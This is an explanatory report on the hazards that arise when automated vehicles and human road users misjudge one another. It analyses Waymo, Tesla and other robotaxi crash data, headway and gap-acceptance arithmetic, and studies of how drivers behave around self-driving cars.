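# Safety hazards when AI agents of differing ability share spaces with people

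## What is the hazard when people and machines misjudge one another's abilities?

A hazard arises when a person or machine acts on a wrong estimate of what the other can do or will do next. People now share roads, pavements and online markets with machines that act without continuous human control. These machines differ widely in ability, and those differences are hard to see from outside. The clearest cases come from road traffic, because two road users often want the same piece of road and have only a second or two to settle who goes first.

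The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), an account of research by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, describes one such case. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street in the United States where there was no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approached and slowed, and the two adults waved it on. Instead, it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family finally began to cross, the car started moving too, and they jumped back onto the pavement while someone in the back seat shouted an apology.

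Each side misread the other. The car's software did not interpret the wave, and the family took a long stop to mean "you go first", as it almost certainly would have meant with a person driving. The researchers found the scene in 18 hours of YouTube footage filmed by enthusiasts trying out the cars, so it illustrates how such a meeting can fail but not how often that happens.

### Who is driving

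Mixed traffic is traffic in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the same roads. The term traditionally meant a mix of motorised and non-motorised vehicles (He, Sun and Yu, 2025, *Sharing the Road*). The newer mix adds a wide spread of competence, meaning how reliably an agent performs a given task under given conditions. A car can be competent on a dry motorway but have very little competence at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

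Manufacturers therefore design each system for particular conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) calls these conditions the operational design domain. Its examples include a feature that works only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings, and a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The limits are not always sharp. In another example, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines can cross a short faded stretch by using its map and following the vehicle ahead, but prompts the human to take over if the lines are missing for longer. A driver in the next lane would not see that the feature was compensating for faded lines or had requested a takeover.

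The same standard sorts driving automation into levels by who does what. At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human supervises constantly. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving while it is on, and a vehicle in that state is an automated vehicle. Level 3 still needs a person who will respond to a request to take over. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. Level 5 systems must do the same, with no limits on operating conditions. SAE International advises against the phrase "automated vehicle" because a level belongs to whichever feature is on. One car might offer cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4.

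The outside of a Tesla Model Y reveals little about whether a person is in charge of it. Private owners can have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes, makes turns and negotiates junctions. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, the feature "requires a fully attentive driver", which places it at Level 2. Tesla also runs a taxi service, which its *Robotaxi* page advertises as driverless. In September, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start* that this service also used the Model Y, except for rides in a purpose-built car in parts of Austin. Tesla's launch video for Dallas and Houston, described by Dnistran in *Tesla’s Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston*, showed a Model Y with no safety monitor in the passenger seat. So two near-identical cars can pull up side by side, one with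 a human legally and practically in charge and the other with nobody inside who could take over. A pedestrian can look for a driver if the light and the windows allow, and an empty seat is informative. But if someone is in the seat, the pedestrian still can't tell whether that person is driving or watching the car drive.

Knowing the level would be of limited help, because it describes who is supposed to be driving and doesn't measure how well anyone drives. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car, for example, is still formally the person ready to take over. The manufacturer assigns the level to describe what the feature is designed to do, and outsiders cannot establish it through tests. SAE International also says that the levels do not rank merit, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3.

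### Overestimating, underestimating, and expecting a human

People can overestimate a machine, underestimate it, or correctly think it competent and then expect it to behave like a competent human. Machines can go wrong about people in corresponding ways. (A machine "misjudges" here only in the sense that its software acts on a wrong prediction.)

When people or machines overestimate each other's abilities, someone can lose a safety margin they needed. A pedestrian may step out because they assume the car has seen them. An occupant of the car may make the same error and stop watching for trouble. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, found that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise the risk before a minor accident. Habit can also lead people to overestimate a machine. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine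 interactions*, describe someone who owns a highly automated car, rents a less automated one, and out of habit relies on it for a task it cannot do.

Machines can also misjudge the vehicles around them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested driving software in staged encounters. In one, a vehicle running Autoware.Universe had the right of way in a roundabout when another vehicle pushed in from the entry lane. The software responded only once the other vehicle was already in its path, and the two collided. This pattern caused several crashes in the tests. The automated vehicle had the right of way each time, but in effect it relied on the other vehicle to yield.

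Underestimating another's abilities is often the safe mistake, but it still causes problems. In another of those tests, an automated vehicle with a green light for a left turn stopped in the junction to let a crossing vehicle through, blocking the traffic behind it. The crossing vehicle faced a red light, but the prediction software didn't account for traffic lights, so it forecast that the crossing vehicle would continue at its current speed.

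People underestimate machines partly because machines change. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two police officers in San Bruno, California, who were discussing how human Waymo's driverless taxis had begun to seem when one made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo cars have also reportedly rolled through stops, although the company says it designs them to halt completely. Anyone who learned a few years ago that these cars always wait at junctions may now start to cross in front of one that does not.

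The last and least obvious error can occur even when everyone judges competence correctly. At American four-way stops, drivers settle who goes first by small movements and quick timing. Barry Brown, interviewed in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), describes self-driving cars that pull up, wait a very long time, set off at the same moment as somebody else and then stop again. Such a car may detect every vehicle around it and brake perfectly well, but other drivers misread its pauses because they interpret them as they would a person's. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan adds that a sudden stop can confuse everyone nearby, even when it is the safest choice on technical grounds.

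Machines can also misjudge people when their software relies on a model of human behaviour that people don't match. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such models may go out of date as people get used to automation and change how they act. They also describe a site, such as a military base, where nearly all the vehicles are automated and the staff have adapted to them. If a few human drivers are added, their driving becomes the unpredictable kind, because everyone there has learned to expect automated driving.

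This hazard can also arise between two machines. An automated car that assumes the car ahead can brake no harder than it can will follow too closely behind one with better brakes. Two cautious cars can both wait at an otherwise empty junction because each predicts that the other will go. A system that learned to predict traffic from recordings of human drivers may expect another company's automated car to slow gradually when it instead stops abruptly.

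### How a misjudgement becomes a collision

Traffic researchers use several terms to describe the margin for error between road users. Time headway is the number of seconds between a vehicle and the one it follows, calculated by dividing the gap by the follower's speed. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their present speed and course; for one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the difference in their speeds. Gap acceptance is the choice to enter a space of a given size in front of another road user.

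Take two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a headway of 1 second, so that 25 m separates them. The leader brakes hard. The follower reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. Since both start from the same speed and slow at the same rate, their braking distances are identical and cancel out. What remains is the distance the follower covers before it reacts: 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 m. It had 25 m, so it hits the leader. With a 2-second headway it would have had 50 m, and would have stopped with 12.5 m to spare. In general the space left over is

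*speed × (headway − reaction time)*

and under these assumptions the follower avoids a crash only if its headway exceeds its reaction time.

Before the leader brakes, both cars are moving at the same speed, so time to collision is infinite and gives no warning. If both brake at 7 m/s², the gap has shrunk to about 17 m by the time the follower reacts and is closing at 10.5 m/s, which leaves 1.6 seconds. The follower's brakes can then only stop the closing speed from growing, and the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of about 38 km/h.

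Whether a following distance is safe depends partly on reaction time and braking ability, which other drivers cannot see. At 25 m/s, a machine that follows at a 1-second headway and reacts in 0.5 seconds stops with 12.5 m to spare if both cars brake equally hard. The driver in front sees the same 25 m gap in the mirror whether a human or a machine is following. A human who reacts in 1.5 seconds has the same 12.5 m margin at a comfortable 2-second headway. But if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower manages only 6, the leader stops in 39 m and the follower needs 52 m once it starts braking. That 13 m difference is slightly more than the margin, so the cars touch.

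Gap acceptance depends even more clearly on predicting what the other party will do. If a driver needs 5 seconds to turn across the path of an oncoming car that is 60 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, the car will arrive in 4 seconds, so the turn works only if the car slows down. Human drivers routinely make turns like this because the other party usually does slow down. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that identified one driver's assumption that another would yield as a key factor in fatal intersection crashes. The hazard therefore predates automation, but automation adds road users whose yielding is harder to predict.

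### Coordinating without being a team

Better communication may not remove this hazard, because people and machines that share a space are not always a team. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, study "mixed-agent groups", in which computer agents and people act together, and they reserve the term "collaboration" for groups whose members share an overarching goal. Road users have no such goal. An automated vehicle, a cyclist and a delivery driver have different destinations, and in Gal and Grosz's words they "do not make a team". They share only a wish not to collide, and each would usually prefer to go first.

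Members of a team can often assume that a colleague will volunteer what the others need to know and cover for a mistake, but strangers at a junction can assume much less. Gal and Grosz point to early work on how social norms can help agents without a shared goal avoid conflict. Much of driving relies on such norms, including the wave from the family at the kerb, but a norm coordinates only those who recognise it. Gal and Grosz also report that early research on collaboration showed that designers had to build in the capacity to work with others from the start because they could not add it later. If that holds for traffic as well, adding a few signals to a car that drives superbly on an empty road will not make it good at encounters.

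### Why average safety does not settle the matter

These misjudgments can still matter even if automated vehicles crash less often than people do. Crash rates matter a great deal, but an average over many miles does not determine how safe a particular encounter is.

A machine can be safer than a person on average but much more dangerous in some conditions. To use invented figures, an automated car might crash a fifth as often as a human driver on 99% of its miles and ten times as often on the other 1%, say near roadworks. If the human rate is the same everywhere, the car's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.3 of the human rate. That is a 70% reduction overall, but road workers would still face ten times the crash risk that a human driver poses.

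The safety of an encounter also depends on both parties. In the braking example, the lead car did nothing wrong, but whether it was hit depended on how closely the car behind followed and how that car reacted. The same vehicle, running the same software, may be safer in a city where people know how it drives than in one where it is new.

Crash statistics can miss some harms, such as the delay to a fire engine held up behind a stopped automated vehicle. An automated vehicle that cannot continue will typically stop, which reduces the immediate risk of a crash. But *When Stopping Fails* (2026), an analysis of publicly documented incidents, finds that stopped vehicles have obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians.

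An update can improve a system's average performance while making its encounters with people worse, at least for a time. Gal and Grosz describe this trade-off in machine learning: an updated system may perform better overall but lose the trust of particular users because its predictions no longer work for them. Researchers have eased the problem by tailoring updates to each user. A self-driving car that meets hundreds of strangers a day cannot be tailored to each of them, and a pedestrian used to last year's version cannot tell that a different one is approaching.

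## Do automated cars crash more or less often than people, and in what ways?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Outsiders can't tell whether this is also true of other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. When a Waymo crashes, the other party has usually run into it.

### Making the records comparable

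The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crashes of driverless Waymos with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo crash data come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. The human crash data come from police records in Arizona, California and Texas. Waymo provided the mileage for its taxis, and the Federal Highway Administration provided it for everyone else. The comparison excludes interstates and freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

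Crash records for automated cars and human drivers count very different events. Until June 2025 the federal order covered almost any physical contact, and one operator reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

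Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the operators' written accounts. They first reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then dropped about a quarter because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or there had been no real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted an airbag deployment as a "yes", but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted both the 80 "yes" and the 79 "maybe" answers, which together made up 22% of the 736 incidents.

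That judgement is subjective, but the federal records offer some outside support. They mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses". Since the police apparently never heard about many of the crashes the researchers counted, the method is probably slightly biased against the automated cars.

Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. There were no deaths, but 50 million miles is too few to show much about fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash involvement over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none.

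### A larger share of fewer crashes

The reduction was much bigger for some kinds of crash than for others. The table uses Teoh and colleagues' counts, with rates per million miles. The two rear-end rows cover only two-vehicle crashes, and the rows do not add up to the total.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes | Share of human crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference in rate |
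|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 100% | 100% | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Other vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 20% | 11% | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| It hits other vehicle from behind | 2 | 3% | 11% | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 36% | 29% | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 6% | 13% | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% |

Crashes in which someone hit the car from behind made up 20% of Waymo's total but only 11% of the human total. Someone who saw only those shares might conclude that Waymos attract rear-end collisions. Per mile, though, other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. The share grew because other kinds of crash fell by even more. In general,

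*relative share = relative rate for that crash type ÷ relative rate for all crashes*

which here is 0.60 ÷ 0.32, or about 1.9. Any crash type whose rate falls by less than the total will take up a larger share of what is left.

The 40% figure rests on only thirteen crashes, and its interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so other drivers may hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit anyone else. The 91% figure rests on only two crashes, but the difference is so large that even the cautious end of its interval is a 63% reduction. For cyclists, three crashes gave a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high, so the study doesn't show whether the Waymo rate is higher or lower.

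One advantage of shares is that they can be calculated without mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used them to compare all the operators that file federal reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among rear-end crashes that caused at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the automated car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Without the largest operator, the ratio for automated cars was about one to seven, but the uncertainty interval was too wide to conclude much about any other company.

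Jang also found reason for caution in using the crash accounts, which operators write themselves, to determine who hit whom. A language model coding the accounts identified the automated car as the striker in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the form's separate contact-area fields showed that it was. Jang therefore used those fields for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues used the written accounts to decide which vehicle struck the other, so their 91% may be somewhat too favourable to automated cars, although people reading closely may do better than the model did.

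### The older finding about rear-end crashes

Automated cars had a reputation for getting rear-ended long before these studies. The best evidence for it came from *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), which covered test cars in California from 2014 to early 2020. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 73% of crashes in automated mode. That share alone has the weakness just described, but Goodall also calculated rates. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars.

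The reporting threshold does not explain that gap. California made companies report every contact, so Goodall used human data that also included trivial bumps, from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. The choice of data matters because the estimates Goodall cites for human drivers range from 1.9 crashes per million miles, counting only those reported to police, to 20.2, counting all of them.

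Surroundings explain part of the difference. Companies tested mostly in busy places, and the volunteers' rate rose to 7.6 per million miles in business and industrial areas. Waymo, which tested mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and its confidence interval overlaps with the volunteers' in those areas. Cruise, a General Motors company that tested mainly in the centre of San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6. Goodall could not tell how much of Cruise's rate was due to the cars and how much to the city, which is one of the densest in the country.

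After allowing for surroundings, the remaining difference was mostly in crashes into stopped cars. Other drivers ran into stationary test cars 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. The difference for moving cars was not significant. Goodall concluded that if the cars' behaviour contributed, the likely problem was when and where they stopped rather than how hard they braked. This fits Barry Brown's account of misread pauses at junctions.

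Goodall's finding could still be right, because the IIHS studied more serious crashes, a later period and driverless taxis instead of test cars with a person at the wheel. But the IIHS data also allow a rough check on minor contacts. Before applying their police-reporting test, the researchers had 372 driverless Waymo incidents of every type and severity, or about 7.4 per million miles. Rear-end strikes were only some of these, so their rate must have been lower than the 10.4 Goodall found for Waymo's test cars and the 7.6 for human drivers in business areas. The comparison is loose because the cities and reporting forms differ, but it suggests that most of the excess in rear-end strikes had gone from Waymo's fleet by 2024.

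Stopping may still play a part in other crashes. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for a human-driven car in the same position. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were not stationary more often than human-driven cars.

### Waymo's own figures, and why cities differ

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 where the human rate predicts 58. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which calculated human crash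 rates from state mileage and police records and sorted crashes into eleven types.

The difference between share and rate is even clearer in the larger sample. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, regardless of which vehicle hit the other, compared with 169 expected. Because the reduction was much larger at intersections, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human benchmark, even though Waymo's rate of them is 48% lower.

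Waymo's safety figures deserve some checking because the company produces them itself. It bases its crash counts on public federal reports and lets anyone download them. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. If that means dividing by 0.68, removing the adjustment would shrink the 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with an airbag deployment, which also show an 82% reduction. Much of this evidence, including the IIHS study, relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

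Two analyses rank the cities differently. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's analysis found the largest reduction in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes, and 84% fewer in Austin after 21 million miles.

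Most of this variation comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's own injury crash rate is fairly even, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate in San Francisco at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most and includes the correction for unreported crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Even on the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury crash rate there was about 76% lower, so it seems clear that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, but much less clear by how much.

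### Compared with whom?

In February, before the IIHS study appeared, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who objected that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The newer figures are only a partial answer, because neither analysis adjusts for time of day. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and there are no mileage data to correct for this difference.

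The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for what happens when a Waymo replaces typical driving, but a lower crash rate than that average does not show that the car drives as well as an alert, sober person. Nobody has separate mileage figures for alert, sober drivers. Vehicle age seems to matter less. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its property damage claims were 88% below those for all human-driven vehicles and 86% below those for human-driven models from 2018 to 2021.

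About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the injury figures because there are fewer people to hurt. Across operators, Jang found that 28% of the driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity. They don't explain any of the reduction in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

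### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Incident counts are available for the other operators, but without mileage they can't be converted into comparable rates or judged as good or bad. In the IIHS data, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents, 10 of them police-reportable. Cruise had 141, 50 of them police-reportable, before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

About a year after Tesla launched its automated taxis in Austin, it had reported 18 incidents, compared with roughly 697 for Waymo. Electrek attributed the difference to how little Tesla's taxis drove. Waymo was running about 3,000 cars and providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week.

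Fortune (2026), in another February article, calculated a crash rate for Tesla from 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. This works out to 17.5 per million miles, with a range of about 10 to 29 from chance alone. Fortune put this at roughly eight times the human rate, which it took to be one crash per 500,000 miles. The rate is about four times Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by human drivers, one per 229,000 miles, and slightly lower than the 20.2 per million that Goodall cites for human contacts of every severity. The comparison with Goodall's figure is too generous to Tesla, because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold at about the time Tesla's service began. Fortune's comparison is too harsh, because companies report crashes more reliably than individuals do. The figures are a reason to examine Tesla more closely, but they can't be compared with Waymo's 1.28 until someone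 applies the same test to Tesla's crash accounts and has reliable mileage.

More recent numbers have the same problem. Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab was in eight crashes in the two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless taxi service at no more than about 8 km/h, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, and both of the crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. NHTSA (2026) estimated in October that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, but we can't tell from the number of cars how far they drive.

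Some federal crash reports describe events that most people wouldn't call crashes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report from Dallas in which the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

### Did the simulations leave out the social part?

Much of the early optimism about automated cars came from simulations. In *Machines meet humans on the social road*, Liu (2024) argues that many of these simulations rested on a mental model in which machines are simply better drivers, without human weaknesses, so adding them to the road must reduce crashes. Liu objects that the simulations ignored or oversimplified how people and machines interact. In Liu's second mental model, the two are different and partly incompatible kinds of driver, so mixing them can cause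 trouble that neither would cause alone. Human drivers might become aggressive towards automated cars, exploit them, pick up bad habits from them, or take risks because they find it hard to drive among them.

Crash records can partly test whether automated cars get hit more because human drivers find them hard to predict. An automated car that never made a mistake, among drivers who treated it like any other car, would hardly ever run into anyone, but other drivers would still run into the back of it about as often as they do with human-driven cars, because that is mostly their error. If they found it hard to predict, they would do so more often. In the IIHS study they did so 40% less often, and the upper end of the interval is only 3% more often. Slower streets may have helped, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large increase in rear-end crashes from unpredictability, at least among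 crashes serious enough to report to the police.

The evidence from intersections counts more clearly against Liu's second model. Drivers depend most on predicting what others will do at intersections, yet Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles there than human drivers did. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. If Waymos and people are incompatible drivers, the resulting harm has been too small to cancel the benefits.

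This doesn't show that the simulations were right. Driverless Waymos covered only about 0.02% of the miles in the IIHS study, so its results are weak evidence about streets where a third of the cars are automated. Goodall's stopped test cars also look like an example of what Liu describes, even if the crashes were mostly minor. Some of the effects on Liu's list would show up in other people's crashes, which these records don't cover.

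### Near misses and other people's crashes

Federal reports on automated cars cover crashes, so they leave out near misses. If an automated taxi stops without warning, no report follows whether the driver behind brakes just in time or with ten seconds to spare. Close following and sharp cut-ins also go unrecorded unless they end in contact. It is therefore impossible to tell from these records whether a fleet is easy to drive around or depends on other people's quick reactions to avoid crashes. Time to collision could separate the two, and the cars' sensors could measure it.

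Crashes between third parties are harder to compare. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a cyclist, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers unless something touched its car. This is reasonable because police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so counting them only for automated cars would bias the result. But if automated cars provoke these crashes more often than human drivers do, this kind of comparison will miss it. Operators must tell NHTSA about crashes to which their car contributed or allegedly contributed, but they first have to learn of the crash, and the car may have driven on by then.

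Researchers could look for the effect by tracking all crashes on particular streets before and after an automated fleet arrives, and comparing them with crashes on similar streets without one. Because the fleet drives only 0.02% of the miles, it would have to cause a great many crashes before they stood out from the normal variation in a city's crash numbers.

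## Do human drivers behave differently around automated cars?

Researchers use traffic recordings, field tests and simulators to look for close following and sharp cut-ins that crash reports miss. They want to know whether people act differently because automated agents are present, which is called behavioural adaptation. Most of the evidence suggests that people leave slightly less room around automated cars than around human-driven ones. Some of that difference probably comes from how steadily automated cars drive rather than from what people think of them, and nobody has shown that the smaller gaps cause crashes.

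### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured how much room drivers leave when they change lanes in front of another vehicle. It used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second recordings from the sensors on Waymo's cars. The sensors also track surrounding traffic, so the recordings show people cutting in ahead of the Waymo and ahead of each other. The study found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles nearby. It measured each gap from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the vehicle behind, as the first car crossed into the lane. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of Waymo cars and 9.57 m ahead of human-driven ones.

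A 2 m difference in samples this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If you picked one cut-in at random from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time. Speed doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 m and 9.25 m. At 50 km/h, a car covers that 1.74 m in about an eighth of a second.

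Both gaps are short. Suppose someone cuts in at 50 km/h, the same speed as the car behind, and immediately brakes as hard as possible. A human driver following them who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of about 21 m to avoid a collision, while an automated car that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs about 7 m. Anyone who cuts in with gaps this short is counting on not having to brake, or on the vehicle behind to widen the gap.

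The medians also don't show that the pattern reverses among the tightest cut-ins. Gaps under 5 m made up 9.1% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars but 14.4% of those ahead of human-driven vehicles, while gaps of 5 to 10 m made up 58.9% and 37.4%, respectively. If people were simply bolder around Waymo cars, we would expect a larger share of gaps under 5 m ahead of them. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking stops such gaps from lasting. This is possible, but the car would have to start braking before the other car had crossed into its lane, and they don't show that it does.

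It also matters whether a gap is shrinking. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, the gap was not closing at entry, so the researchers could calculate a time to collision for only 61 of them. They give inconsistent reasons for this. In one passage they write that the Waymo was going at least as fast as the car cutting in, but in their speed figures the car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster, and so pulling away. Ahead of human-driven vehicles, the difference was 3.8 km/h. If nobody changed speed, the typical gap ahead of a Waymo would grow to match the typical gap ahead of a human-driven vehicle after about 2.3 seconds.

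A faster car that is already in front of a Waymo is pulling away from it, so the larger speed difference doesn't support Alhuraish and colleagues' interpretation that drivers close in on the Waymo faster because they expect it to make room. The one cut-in they describe in detail is more alarming, because the gap shrinks to 5 m and the time to collision falls to 1.1 seconds. They call it representative, but the gap was already closing when the car cut in, which was true of fewer than one in ten cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars.

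A more basic problem is that the reported minimum distances are inconsistent with the entry gaps. The researchers define minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper separation during the lane change, so it can't be larger than the gap at entry. Yet the median minimum distances are 12.10 m ahead of Waymo cars and 13.21 m ahead of human-driven ones, several metres more than the entry gaps. The excess for Waymo cars is 4.5 m, roughly the length of a car, so the researchers may have measured minimum distance between the centres of the vehicles. At least one of the two measures isn't what the paper describes. The groups' median minimum distances differ by only 1.1 m.

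Even if the 2 m figure is accurate, it may not reflect what drivers think of automation. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo cars leave more space ahead, which could produce the pattern by changing which lane changes are possible. The counts also do not show whether people cut in on Waymo cars more often, because each clip contains one Waymo and often many human-driven vehicles.

### How well the dataset represents ordinary driving

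The driving in the Waymo recordings may be unusually smooth. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the recordings with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, filmed in January 2023. They concluded that the Waymo dataset contains too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. For example, when queues moved off at traffic lights, the Phoenix taxis followed the human-driven car ahead after about 2 seconds, quicker than any case in the Waymo data.

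The mismatch has at least two possible causes. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position at a given moment using frames from before and after it, which smooths out sudden movements. The recorded driving is also old, because Waymo has added map and sensor data to the collection since 2021 but no new journeys. Zhang and colleagues could not determine how much smoothing, newer driving software and differences between cities each contributed.

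Their own evidence on lane changes is thin. They had only 13 from Phoenix, all made by the taxi, so they didn't test how people cut in front of it. They compared each of the 13 with 200 from the Waymo dataset and treated the 2,600 resulting pairs as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than 13 lane changes can justify.

Smoothing probably didn't create the cut-in difference, because Waymo's software also smooths the tracks of human-driven vehicles. The age of the data is a bigger problem. If people adapt to automated cars, they adapt to how those cars drive, and Waymo's cars had become noticeably more assertive by 2025. The 2 m difference therefore reflects how people responded to software that Waymo has since replaced.

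### A car that only looked automated

To separate the effect of drivers' beliefs from that of the car's driving, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, used the same car and professional driver on every run. Eighteen men drove their own cars around this car, a Toyota Prius, on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands. On some runs the Prius had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver kept his hands low on the wheel, out of sight.

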